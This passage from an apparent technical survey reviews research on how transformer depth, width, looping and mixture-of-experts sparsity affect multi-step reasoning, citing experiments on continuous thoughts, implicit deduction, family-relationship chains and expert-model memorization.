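Language models already trained to predict text behave differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, to use continuous thoughts on ProsQA. It answered 99.0 per cent of the questions correctly both with the thoughts and with them removed. In three other models, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The first thought already represented the correct answer most strongly, and the later thoughts only preserved it.

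Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call this a shortcut. GPT-2 may have searched the graph across its 12 layers or exploited some regularity in the puzzles, and the experiment does not show which. Either way, the model did not need to spread the search over several thoughts.

Other experiments feed mixtures to large models without further training. In a method called Soft Thinking, the model's next input is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model has just given them. If two continuations are both likely, the model should in principle be able to pursue both. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested this on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Averaged over eight benchmarks, Soft Thinking scored 2.3 to 6.4 percentage points lower than ordinary sampling.

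To find out why, Wu and colleagues collected nearly a million reasoning steps from one of the models, QwQ-32B, on competition mathematics. They compared the model's prediction from the mixture with its predictions from the most likely token alone and the second most likely alone. The mixture gave almost the same result as the most likely token, and often a completely different one from the second. They then mixed pairs of tokens with different meanings 60 to 40 and followed them through the layers. Signs of both continuations grew stronger over the first two or three layers. After that, the first token's continuation dominated and the second's faded.

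The benchmark results are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the mixtures were almost entirely one token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured the mixtures' entropy, which is 0 for a single token and 0.69 for an even mixture of two, and found an average of 0.18 in QwQ-32B. Many of the more even mixtures combined punctuation marks or prepositions, not alternative lines of reasoning. The 60-to-40 test does not have this weakness.

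In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) tested even and uneven mixtures using questions with clear answers. One input was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", followed by a question about its colour. A model that preserved the mixture would put half its probability on red. The actual figure averaged 99.5 per cent across several sets of words and wordings.

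Backour also scored eight models on 1,000 questions about mixtures of two words. A score of 1 means the final layer preserves the proportions exactly, and 0 means it switches abruptly from one word to the other at the halfway point. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score fell from 0.632 for the model with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.130 for the one with 27 billion. In the Gemma 4 family, it fell from 0.475 for the smallest model tested to 0.160 for the largest, which has 31 billion parameters. Untrained copies of the same networks scored between 0.569 and 0.818, so most of the loss comes from training.

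Larger models do worse, which is evidence against the idea that extra width alone leads a model to keep more candidates open. But a model trained on ordinary text has never been given blurred inputs and always has to produce a single next token, so it makes sense for it to treat a blurred input as the nearest real word. It may still represent several candidates in some other form.

Soft Thinking also has a problem that better layers would not solve. Backour analyzes a mixture of two tokens under the assumption that the network preserves it perfectly. Let u be the difference between their weights, so that u = 0 for an even mixture and 1 or −1 for a pure token. If neither token has an overall advantage, the next step gives

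u′ = tanh(Lu/2)

where L measures how differently the two tokens make the model rank the possible continuations, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. If L is above 2, small differences grow. With L = 4, a mixture of 51 to 49 becomes about 90 to 10 after six steps. If L is below 2, differences shrink. With L = 1, mixtures of 70 to 30 and 30 to 70 are both within one percentage point of even after five steps, and the model can no longer tell them apart. The values Backour measured in one Qwen and one Gemma model were mostly above 2.

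Correcting the weights at each step would require knowing how the context distorts them. Backour proves that for K candidates this can take at least K − 1 separate numbers, which change with the context. The proof assumes that the context can shift all the proportions independently, but Backour did not measure whether it does.

The feedback loop runs through the model's output probabilities, so it does not affect candidates that a model carries from layer to layer within a single forward pass. Coconut avoids the loop by feeding back the vector itself. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues note that their results do not cover this internal reasoning, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Backour looked for a search frontier inside a large model's ordinary forward pass.

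## Experiments that vary depth and width on reasoning tasks

Researchers who train the same kind of network at different depths and widths are usually looking for either the shape that best predicts ordinary text or the shape that best solves problems with many steps. These shapes can differ because few words in ordinary text depend on a long chain of steps, so a model can get better at predicting text without getting any better at search.

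Prediction loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss 0.12 nats lower means that the model's typical probability for the right token is about 13 per cent higher.

### The shape with the lowest loss

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss depends strongly on its number of weights and only weakly on how they are arranged. A model with 6 layers and vectors of 4,288 numbers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 layers and vectors of 1,600. The same year, Levine and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that extra layers are far more valuable than extra width only up to a depth that grows with the logarithm of the width. Beyond that depth, the two contribute about equally. Extrapolating from small trained models, they judged GPT-3, which has 96 layers, too deep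 for its size.

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, claim that beyond a critical depth, adding layers makes the loss worse, even though it adds weights. They attribute this to the training signal weakening as it passes back from the output, so that the earliest layers of a deep network learn little. They also claim that the best depth grows with training compute C as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34. A thousandfold increase in compute would then call for about 2.3 times as many layers and more than ten times the width.

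The evidence comes from 30 models with between 27 million and 6.9 billion weights. In the largest comparison, a model with 64 layers and 6.38 billion weights had a loss of 2.417, while one with 32 layers and 6.86 billion weights had a loss of 2.298. The deeper model is 7 per cent smaller, but this accounts for only about 0.013 of the 0.12-nat difference under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, in which loss is proportional to the number of weights to the power −0.076.

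The training recipe is a more serious problem. Fahim and Karim trained each shape once, using the same random seed and peak learning rate for every model. The best learning rate can change with a network's shape, so a setting that suits 32 layers may handicap 64. They accept that methods for stabilizing deep networks might raise the critical depth. Their error bars show how much the loss fluctuated near the end of a single run, not how much it would vary between runs. At a width of 512, for example, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32, and this small rise and fall could easily be noise.

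The two exponents have weaker support than the 64-layer result. Fahim and Karim derive them from constants in Kaplan and colleagues' paper rather than fitting them to the 30 models. The derivation also drops the penalty for excess depth. Without that penalty, their formula for the loss depends only on depth times width squared, so it gives the same loss for all models of the same size, whatever their shape. Putting the constants into the printed formula gives an exponent of about 0.28 for both depth and width.

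Their critical depth is also inconsistent. Their practical rule puts it at about 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width, so GPT-3 should have 23 layers. But their own best models with roughly 1, 3 and 7 billion weights have 24, 40 and 32 layers, while the rule gives 18, 19 and 20. Elsewhere they say that critical depth grows as the width to the power 0.44. Starting from their value of 15 layers at a width of 512, this gives about 62 layers for GPT-3. GPT-3 would then be about one and a half times as deep as it should be, instead of four times.

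Much of the data fits the older finding that a model's shape matters little. Among the models with a little over a billion weights, those with 12, 24 and 48 layers had losses of 2.847, 2.821 and 2.839. The loss rose clearly only in the thinnest models, reaching 2.978 with 80 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. At 3 billion weights, models with 16, 24 and 40 layers had losses within 0.034 of one another.

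Other experiments suggest that the best depth grows considerably with model size. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, trained models of about 41, 134 and 374 million weights on 131 billion tokens of web text. The best depths for predicting text were 5, 12 and 24 layers. Depth therefore grew nearly fivefold as size grew ninefold, whereas Fahim and Karim's exponents imply that it would grow by a factor of about 1.4. The comparison is rough because the loss is nearly flat around each best depth. Going from one layer to two helped a great deal, and going from two to four helped much less. A one-layer model's loss was 0.46 nats higher than that of the best model in the smallest size class, and 0.69 nats higher in the largest.

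Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, compared two ways of enlarging a 12-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers. Adding six layers added 43 million weights, and widening the vectors to 1,152 numbers added 126 million. The extra layers reduced the loss more per added weight. At this scale, 18 layers were still worthwhile, although Fahim and Karim's practical rule sets the limit at 16 layers for vectors of 768 numbers.

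Together these studies make it likely that very thin, deep models predict text worse than wider ones when trained in the usual way. They don't establish a general rule for how depth should grow, and none of these losses measures how many search steps a model can complete.

### Equal weights and equal computation

A fair comparison of networks with different depths and widths has to hold something constant, usually the number of weights. In an ordinary transformer, this also keeps the computation per token roughly constant, since each weight takes part in about one multiplication per token. The exception is attention, where comparing positions with one another adds computation in every layer, and the amount grows with the length of the text.

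Petty and colleagues kept the number of weights constant as they added layers by narrowing the feed-forward blocks, but they left the attention in each layer unchanged. A 24-layer model in their study therefore has 24 times as many attention operations as a one-layer model. Some of the benefit they attribute to depth may come from this additional attention and not from the longer chain of steps.

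One study tested whether deeper models are better at combining familiar parts in new ways. In one task, a model that has seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence must translate a sentence with "hedgehog" as the object into a logical formula. Another task turns English sentences from active to passive. Each model was fine-tuned on a set of examples and then tested on combinations it had not seen.

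Deeper models usually did better, but on three of the four tasks the gains stopped after two to six layers, regardless of model size. Almost all the improvement was on sentences that put known words in new places. When the sentence structure was new, for example with clauses nested more deeply than in training, even the deepest of the largest models failed consistently. More layers made it possible to process deeper nesting, but training still did not produce a general rule for it.

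Petty and colleagues also checked whether deeper models did better only because they were better language models. They stopped pretraining the deeper models early, once these predicted text as well as a shallower one, and then fine-tuned them. The deeper models still generalized better, which is good evidence that depth helps generalization in a way that pretraining loss does not measure.

These tasks are a weak test of search within one forward pass, though. The model writes its formula or sentence token by token and can read what it has already written, so even a two-layer model gets many serial steps. Petty and colleagues recommend shallower models than usual because running time is roughly proportional to the number of layers, even when the total work is the same.

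### Six rounds of deduction in one pass

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* tests models that must answer without writing out steps. Each problem lists facts and rules, such as "if A and B, then C", and the model must decide whether a particular statement follows. The standard method is to apply every rule whose premises are known, add the conclusions to the facts, and repeat. In general this problem is P-complete, so probably no method can solve it in far fewer serial steps.

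The models trained on problems with up to 30 statements and six rounds of deduction. They learned both to answer directly and to write a chain of thought before answering. The test problems came from a different generator, which builds the rules in ordered levels and mixes in distracting rules.

On test problems of the length seen in training, the model with 8 layers answered 85.7 per cent correctly without written steps and 97.4 per cent with them. Adding layers closed this gap. Accuracy without written steps rose to 96.6 per cent with 16 layers, 99.3 per cent with 24 and 100.0 per cent with 128. With written steps, the 128-layer model scored 99.9 per cent.

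Increasing width did not have the same effect as increasing depth. Widening the 8-layer model from 4 attention heads to 6, 8, 11 and 16, with the vector growing in proportion, gave direct accuracies between 89.5 and 93.0 per cent. The widest model scored 90.6 per cent, although it has about 34 million weights, as many as the 128-layer model. Training the original 8-layer model for four times as long raised its accuracy only to 87.2 per cent.

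Another set of runs varied depth and width together, with three random seeds for each shape. The table gives the average accuracy on problems with six rounds of deduction, drawn from the same generator as the training problems. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

| Layers | Numbers per vector | One premise per rule | Three premises per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 85% | 58% |
| 2 | 256 | 85% | 59% |
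| 2 | 512 | 73% | 53% |
| 4 | 128 | 88% | 60% |
| 4 | 256 | 92% | 60% |
| 4 | 512 | 92% | 67% |
| 8 | 128 | 95% | 78% |
| 8 | 256 | 95% | 81% |
| 8 | 512 | 96% | 83% |

With four layers, making the vector four times as long added 4 percentage points on one-premise problems and 7 on three-premise problems. Doubling the number of layers at the narrowest width added 7 points on one-premise problems and 18 on three-premise problems. With two layers, extra width did not help, and the drop at a vector length of 512 probably reflects a training run that went wrong, since results varied widely across the three seeds.

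If every rule has one premise, deduction is the same as following a path through a graph. Two consecutive rules can be combined into one, so a network can double the number of steps it covers with each layer, and six rounds of deduction need only about three layers.

Rules with three premises are much harder to combine. Suppose two rules lead to each premise, and each of those rules also has three premises. Combining two rounds then turns one rule into eight, with up to nine premises each. Combining four rounds gives about 5 × 10¹¹ rules with up to 81 premises each, unless some of the premises coincide. Applying the rules one round at a time avoids this growth but needs one layer per round.

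The 8-layer models seem to use both approaches. When the researchers read off the answer at each layer, it usually settled after about log₂(rounds) layers for one-premise rules, but only after as many layers as rounds for three-premise rules. This read-out can't identify the exact algorithm, but the pattern matches the theory of which searches parallelize well.

Direct answers came within one percentage point of CoT at every proof length only in models with at least 48 layers, although six or seven layers should be enough for six rounds if each layer can carry out one. This difference remains unexplained. The extra layers may help to recover statements that interfere with one another in the same vector, or the models may have learned an inefficient mixture of methods.

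Proofs longer than those in training were harder for every model. On problems with seven to twelve rounds, direct accuracy rose from 62.7 per cent with 8 layers to 93.2 per cent with 128, but CoT with 128 layers reached 98.3. The 128-layer model has more than enough layers for twelve rounds, so the shortfall comes from what it learned. Direct accuracy on these problems was lower with 96 layers than with 64, but the results appear to come from one run per depth, so small differences between depths mean little.

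### When extra layers do not train

Depth helped in these experiments only because the models were also trained to write out proofs. Without that training, their accuracy when answering test problems directly was 65.6 per cent with 8 layers, 53.9 with 16 and 61.6 with 32. An experimenter who trained on final answers alone might conclude that deduction doesn't benefit from depth. The written proofs give the network a target for each step, and it apparently uses the same internal computations when it answers directly.

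Shortcuts in the data can also make depth seem not to matter. In randomly generated problems, the statement in question tends to be provable if it appears in many rules. In the original training data, the correlation between its number of appearances and the right answer was 0.43. A shallow network can therefore score well by counting appearances, without deducing anything.

To remove this clue, the researchers added a near-copy of each problem with the opposite answer, which reduced the correlation to 0.08. Among models that also trained on written proofs, this raised direct accuracy on the differently built test problems by about seven percentage points on average. The near-copies doubled the training data, but a version with the original number of problems gained about as much. Without the written proofs, though, the near-copies made direct answers much worse on the kind of problem used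 in training, because the models lost the easy clues and did not find the real method.

The same two difficulties may affect the graph experiments of Yehudai and colleagues, in which five model shapes with 1 to 10 layers performed about equally well. A tie between shallow and deep models can mean that the task needs few serial steps, but it can also mean that models can do well on the test by using a shortcut, or that training failed to use the additional layers.

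### Choosing the first step of a calculation

A model can still need depth even when it writes out its steps. In 2024, Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch to write full solutions to artificial grade-school word problems. A model with 16 layers and vectors of 576 numbers solved longer problems than one with 4 layers and vectors of 1,920 numbers, even though the shallow model was at least twice as large.

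The reason is that a model has to choose its first step before it has written anything that could help. A word problem may mention a dozen quantities, only some of which affect the answer, and to choose a useful first step the model has to work backwards from the question through several dependencies. Ye and colleagues found signs of this inside the trained models, which had already identified the necessary quantities before writing the first line of the solution. Quantities further from the question took more layers to identify.

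This planning is a small search inside the forward pass, and chain of thought can't replace it unless the model also writes the planning out. A model that first wrote down every quantity and its dependencies would presumably need fewer layers. Ye and colleagues trained their models on solutions that contained only the necessary steps, which made the problem harder for shallow models than it had to be.

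### Running the same layers again

Adding layers normally adds weights, so a deeper model has both more serial steps and more stored information. Looping separates the two by running the same layers more than once. A 12-layer model looped twice uses as much computation as a 24-layer model but stores only 12 layers of weights. It can therefore be compared with a shallower model that has the same number of weights, or with a model that uses the same computation but has more weights.

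In 2025, Saunshi and colleagues reported that looped models nearly matched ordinary models of the same total depth on addition, chains of look-ups and simple mathematics problems. Looped language models predicted text less well than ordinary models with the same computation, but they came close on reasoning tests and sometimes did better. Storing facts seems to require weights, while multi-step reasoning gains more from serial steps. These results suggest that the model shape with the lowest loss may not be the one that reasons best.

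The deduction experiments support the same conclusion. A single layer run eight times, with its own feed-forward block, answered 95.9 per cent of the test problems correctly, compared with 89.1 per cent for eight separate layers of the same kind, each averaged over three seeds. A rule of logic works the same way in every round, so a network that reuses its weights needs to learn it only once.

*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (Sapunov, 2026) directly measures a tradeoff between width and serial steps in a looped model. The model runs one block up to 18 times on a hard Sudoku puzzle and learns when to stop. A small penalty for each additional run favors stopping early. The input includes the 81 cells and extra positions, called memory tokens, where the model can store intermediate results, so width here means the number of positions.

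With 8 memory tokens, the model ran the block 11.6 times on average and solved 57.1 per cent of the puzzles. With 32, it ran the block 10.3 times and solved 56.9 per cent. With 64, it ran the block 8.25 times and solved 54.9 per cent. Going from 8 to 64 memory tokens increased the number of positions by 63 per cent and reduced serial runs by 29 per cent, so total work rose by about 16 per cent.

Width replaced some serial steps in this experiment with a modest penalty, but only over a narrow range, and this curve comes from one seed. Adding memory never raised accuracy much above 58 per cent. Serial steps help a network little if it has nowhere to store intermediate results. With no memory tokens, this model solved 2.5 per cent of the puzzles even when it could use all 18 runs, although other looped designs work without such tokens.

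Sapunov's runs also show how much chance affects the training of deep or looped networks. With 16 memory tokens and the model run exactly 18 times on each puzzle, three seeds solved 44.9, 52.0 and 63.4 per cent of the puzzles. When the model could choose when to stop, the usual starting values led most training runs to settle on stopping early, and only 4 of 13 learned to solve more than a fifth of the puzzles. Starting with a strong preference for continuing prevented this for memory sizes from 8 to 32. A study that trains each network shape only once could mistake such a failure for a limit of the shape.

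### A thousand layers for reaching goals

The largest gains from depth come from a different field, the control of simulated robots. Networks in this field typically had only a few layers, but in 2025 Wang and colleagues trained networks of up to 1,024 layers to move simulated robots to given goals, without rewards or demonstrations. On several tasks, performance improved in jumps as depth increased, and the deepest networks showed new behaviour, such as making a humanoid vault over a wall.

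Width helped much less than depth, as in the humanoid comparison that Liu and colleagues use as evidence for the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. However, this is not a clean test of serial search, because the network selects one movement at a time and receives the result before selecting the next, so the whole task involves far more serial steps than the network has layers. Depth may have helped mainly by improving the network's estimates of which positions are close to the goal.

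Training such deep networks required several standard techniques, including residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, and normalization, which keeps the numbers in a steady range. Fahim and Karim's language models also had both, so the presence of these techniques doesn't explain why the two results differ. The experiments differ in task, training signal and starting depth. One went from 4 layers to 64 in a field where networks are usually shallow, and the other went from 32 to 64 in a field where dozens of layers are already common.

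### Do trained models use their layers?

A network may have more layers than it uses. In 2025, Csordás and colleagues found that in pretrained language models, layers in the second half changed the vectors passed between layers much less than those in the first half, and skipping them affected the output less. On questions that required several facts in sequence, they found no sign that later layers combined the results of earlier ones.

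Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, revisited the question with a task whose difficulty they could control. Each story states a chain of two to ten family relationships, and the model has to name, in a single token, the relationship between the first and last person, so all the reasoning has to happen before it outputs anything. Csordás and colleagues had averaged over all the tokens of longer answers, which could hide extra computation at the few difficult tokens.

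Curth and colleagues applied each model's final read-out to the vector at every layer to see at which layer the right answer appeared. They also changed one relationship in a story and restored the original vector at a single position and layer. If this brought back the original answer, information about that relationship must have passed through that point.

The 29 pretrained models had between about 120 million and 14 billion weights. In most of the smaller ones, answers began to emerge at the same layer for short and long chains. In several of the larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answers to short chains emerged a few layers earlier than answers to long ones. Longer chains also led most models to start moving information between positions sooner. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that models use more depth on harder problems.

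The read-out is an imperfect guide. In Phi-4-Reasoning, up to half the answers to ten-step stories were correct at some middle layer, but only about a tenth were still correct at the final layer. By then, the most likely token was often a row of underscores, possibly because the model had been trained for a different question format. Computation in the later layers can therefore affect the form of the output without helping to solve the problem.

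Family relationships are also easy to combine, since two often merge into one, as when a father's brother is an uncle. A ten-step chain therefore needs only about four rounds of merging in pairs, and a model with 28 or 40 layers has far more layers than that. A model that leaves layers idle on this task might still be able to use them on a search with a longer chain of dependent steps.

Width can also go unused, since larger models contain more attention heads that can stand in for one another. Chen and colleagues removed one head at a time and measured how much of the damage they could repair by rescaling another head in the same layer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the best replacement repaired an average of 27 per cent of the damage in the 1.5-billion-weight model and 44 per cent in the 14-billion-weight model.

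Chen and colleagues suggest that widening a model creates more of this duplication than deepening it. In their small models, widening raised the average repair from 21 to 25 per cent, while adding six layers left it at about 22. But the wider model also had 18 heads per layer instead of 12, which gave each head more possible replacements. When they allowed only two candidates for each head, the average repair was about 13.3 per cent in both enlarged models. Most of the apparent difference therefore comes from the number of heads to choose from.

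Training can change how much depth a model uses. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction, here only to the attention weights. The fully fine-tuned models used many more layers to combine relationships and reached the answers to longer chains in later layers. They also lost their general language ability entirely, and their accuracy fell on stories of 11 to 15 steps. LoRA preserved general ability and accuracy on these longer stories, although they contain more siblings and may be easier than their length suggests.

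The LoRA models also used more layers to combine information when chains were longer, but their answers emerged at about the same layer regardless of difficulty. They still used the early layers to assemble words from tokens, as the original models had. Curth and colleagues think that preserving general language ability limits which layers are available for harder reasoning. A pretrained model with 28 layers probably has fewer than 28 serial steps available for a search.

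## Sparse experts and stored answers

Experiments that vary depth and width mostly use dense models, which use every weight to process every token. Most of the largest language models are now mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which store many times more weights than they use for any one token. This way of widening a model adds the least computation, almost none, although the extra weights take up memory.

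### One expert layer

In an MoE layer, a small router chooses which experts process each token. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, describe the standard design. For each position in the text, the layer does the following:

- The router multiplies the position's vector x by a table of weights, which gives one score sᵢ for each expert.
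- It keeps the k highest scores and ignores the other experts.
- It turns the k scores into shares that add up to 1. Expert i's share gᵢ is e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(sⱼ) over the chosen experts.
- Each chosen expert processes x, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to their shares: y = Σ gᵢ · FFNᵢ(x).

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 0.5, 1 and −1, and k is 2. The layer runs the first and third experts and outputs 0.73 times the first result plus 0.27 times the third. The next token may go to a different pair. Training penalizes the router for sending most tokens to the same few experts.

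The chosen experts run in parallel, and none receives another's output until the next layer. An expert layer therefore has almost no more serial steps than an ordinary feed-forward block. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that expert models probably have less serial depth than dense ones.

### 26.7 billion weights stored, 3.8 billion used

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek trained a dense model and an expert model on the same 262 billion tokens. Both models do the same amount of computation per token.

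| | Dense-4B | MoE-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 30 | 30 |
| Numbers per vector | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Total parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 3.8 billion | 3.8 billion |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 33.0% | 48.8% |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 35.5% | 58.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 15.2% | 28.3% |

For each token, every layer of the expert model runs six experts chosen from 72, plus two shared experts that process every token. Each layer has about 156 million possible sets of six. Adding another 72 experts to each layer would nearly double the model's size, but each token would still pass through 30 layers with eight experts in each, and its vectors would still have 2,560 numbers. The only extra computation per token would be 72 more router scores in each layer, or about 184,000 multiplications, while an average layer already uses about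 127 million weights per token.

Extra experts are a different kind of width from extra units. Widening an ordinary network usually improves its performance even if connections are randomly removed before training to keep the number of weights the same, as long as the network still trains well. Every unit in that network runs on every input, whereas a token in an expert model gets no benefit from experts the router did not choose.

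### A limit that no number of experts removes

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, argue that extra experts improve memorization more than reasoning. They prove a limit on reasoning for a small piece of graph search, in which the model is given a list of a graph's edges and must decide whether a path of two edges connects a source to a destination.

In a one-layer model, the vector size times the number of attention heads must be at least proportional to |V|/log N, regardless of the number of experts. Here |V| is the number of nodes, N is the number of tokens, and each stored number has about log N bits.

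In the proof, one person knows the source's neighbours and another knows the destination's. They must exchange about |V| bits in the worst case to find out whether the two lists overlap. A one-layer transformer combines the two lists only in the attention output at the final position. The router and the experts use only that output, so if it holds too few bits, no choice of expert can recover the missing information.

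A dense model can solve the problem with one head and a vector that has one entry per node. Attention averages the tokens, so the entry for a node joined to both ends is twice as large as the entry for a node joined to only one. A threshold then detects any doubled entry. For 1,000 nodes, this takes vectors of 1,000 numbers, while the lower bound is on the order of 100.

The difference matters when the total number of parameters is fixed. A model that divides its parameters among K experts must have vectors about √K times shorter than those of a dense model of the same size. Once K exceeds roughly (log N)², the vectors are too short for the problem. With 2,000 tokens, that happens at about 120 experts, ignoring constants.

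This limit comes from the short vector, not from the experts. The proof allows any function after attention, so a dense model with the same short vector also fails, however large its feed-forward block. An expert model with a long enough vector succeeds. The theorem is therefore a reason not to shorten the vector in order to add experts. It covers only one layer, and Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer construction shows how much a second layer can reduce the information that attention must bring to one position.

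Jelassi and colleagues also prove that experts are very efficient at memorizing arbitrary yes-or-no labels for n random input vectors. The router uses the signs of a vector's first log₂ K numbers to pick one of K experts, so each expert memorizes only about n/K of the labels. For a hundred million vectors of 1,000 numbers each, and ignoring constants and logarithms, about 300 experts can store the labels with about 600,000 active parameters. A dense model needs on the order of a hundred million parameters, all of them active.

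### Phone books and shortest paths

Jelassi and colleagues tested both predictions on models with 12 layers. In the first test, they had models memorize phone books of random names and numbers, and recorded the largest book each model could recall with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The size of this book depended on the model's total number of parameters, active or inactive. An expert model with 42 million active parameters memorized more than a dense model with ten times as many.

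In the second test, models had to write out a shortest path in a new 50-node graph. Accuracy rose as dense models got wider, but increasing the number of experts from 8 to 64 did not consistently improve it. Active parameters predicted the results much better than total parameters.

Larger models trained on ordinary text and mathematics, with 20 layers and up to 2.1 billion parameters, showed a similar split. Expert models matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on questions about facts, but did worse on commonsense and math tests. The larger expert models also had a bigger gap between their scores on math problems from the training data and on new ones, which suggests they had memorized more of the training problems.

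These comparisons put expert models at a disadvantage, because a dense model with the same total parameters does far more computation per token. When Jelassi and colleagues instead compared models that predicted text equally well, expert and dense models did about equally well on reasoning. All the models in each set had the same number of layers, so the results show that adding experts is a poor substitute for larger vectors, but not how adding experts compares with adding layers.

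### When more experts make reasoning worse

Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning can get worse, not just level off, as experts are added. They trained 16-layer models on 125 billion tokens, varying the vector size from 512 to 2,048, the experts per layer from 8 to 256, and the experts used per token from 2 to 16.

When the vector size and k were held constant, models with more experts always predicted ordinary text better. They also scored higher on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. On GSM8K and a harder variant called GSM-Plus, scores rose and then fell as experts were added. Scores on two programming tests also rose and then fell for models trained mainly on code.

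Nakamura and colleagues explain the pattern with two quantities, one of which is active compute, the amount of computation the model does per token. Among models that predicted text equally well, those that used more experts per token did better at math. Using a small fraction of the experts was still best when models did little computation per token, but the best fraction rose as computation per token increased.

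The other quantity is the number of training tokens per stored parameter. Math scores peaked at about 20, or about six billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. Adding experts divides the same training data among more of them. With two experts per token, each of 8 experts trains on about 31 billion tokens on average, but each of 256 trains on only about one billion. One billion tokens may be enough for an expert to store facts but too few for it to learn a general method.

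The decline also appeared in models with 32 layers, and it persisted after reinforcement learning on math problems and when the most common of 128 sampled answers was used. Removing GSM8K's training problems and imitations of them from the data lowered scores but left the pattern in place, although it changed somewhat after reinforcement learning. Using more experts per token only at test time brought no lasting gain, so the model has to learn to use the additional computation during training.

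The peak probably won't always fall at 20 tokens per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues note that a larger training set could make sparser models better at reasoning too.

### Evidence from 2026

Later work supports the data explanation. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8.5 billion parameters on repeated text. Expert models got worse faster than dense ones as repetition increased, and the effect depended on total rather than active parameters.

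In *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026) prove a related result for a simplified fitting problem. If a model has K experts with d parameters each and is trained on n examples, its error from limited data is roughly proportional to Kd/n, plus a term for the router. Running only two of 64 experts cuts the computation 32-fold but does not reduce the number of examples needed in the worst case, because different inputs use different experts and the data has to train all of them.

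The claim that reasoning saturates has held up less well. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026), a paper from Meta, compared models with 1 to 16 times as many experts as each token uses. At equal training compute, more experts improved the average score on GSM8K and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, at all three model sizes. Models with 0.3 billion active parameters and at least eight times as many experts as each token uses did better than a dense model with 1 billion parameters.

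This need not contradict Nakamura and colleagues. At the training budget for that comparison, the model with a ratio of eight had about 210 training tokens per stored parameter, far above 20, and they also predict that more experts should help in that range. The models of Cheng and colleagues are a stronger counterexample to any fixed rule. Their expert model had only about ten training tokens per parameter but scored 23 percentage points higher on GSM8K than the dense model. A version with fewer experts might have done better still, but sparse experts clearly help with more than recalling trivia.

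Adding experts can also leave less memory for depth. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (Liew, Shinzato and Dong, 2026) reports that having more experts slightly lowers performance when memory is limited, because the model needs fewer layers or shorter vectors to make room for them. Some of these drawbacks would not show up in prediction loss alone. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that greater sparsity lowers the achievable loss at every compute budget tested, but in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, math scores fell while the loss was still improving.

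Looped expert models provide the most direct comparison of stored width and serial steps. They run their middle layers several times, and the router can choose different experts on each pass. Chen and colleagues trained a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters and an ordinary expert model with 2.9 billion, using the same total training compute for each.

| Model | Passes | GSM8K | BBH | TriviaQA |
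|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2.9 billion | 1 | 42.9% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Looped, 1.3 billion | 1 | 10.5% | 18.6% | 18.2% |
| Looped, 1.3 billion | 3 | 41.0% | 30.1% | 25.6% |
| Looped, 1.3 billion | 5 | 41.2% | 31.8% | 27.0% |

With three or more passes, the looped model roughly matched the larger one on reasoning but scored far lower on factual questions. The larger model also trained on about twice as many tokens, which accounts for some of its lead on TriviaQA. The looped model was trained to use several passes, so its low scores with one pass exaggerate the benefit of looping. Almost all the gain on GSM8K came by the third pass, and the law fitted by Chen and colleagues implies a limit to what further passes can add.

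### A table in place of the early layers

Stored information can also directly reduce the number of layers a model needs. A language model uses several layers to identify what a familiar phrase refers to. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an earlier analysis of how a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the final word, the model represents a country in the first three layers, then a royal title, and Diana herself only at layer 6.

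Engram adds a large table of stored vectors to a mixture-of-experts model. At two of the 30 layers, it uses the last two or three tokens as a key, fetches the matching entries and adds them to the position's vector. The current vector controls how much of each entry is added, so an entry that doesn't fit the context can have little effect. Each look-up takes the same time however large the table is.

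Cheng and colleagues moved 5.7 billion parameters from experts into this table, keeping the total size and the computation per token the same. Scores rose more on BBH (5.0 percentage points) and MATH (2.4) than on TriviaQA (1.9). The researchers suggest that the look-ups free the early layers for other work. By one measure of similarity, the vectors at layer 5 of the new model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the original.

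Cheng and colleagues measured the similarity at the last token of named people, places and organizations, where a table of phrases should help most, so the result doesn't show that the model gains seven layers of reasoning. A gain of 2.4 points on MATH also suggests that the model turns only part of the saving into better reasoning.

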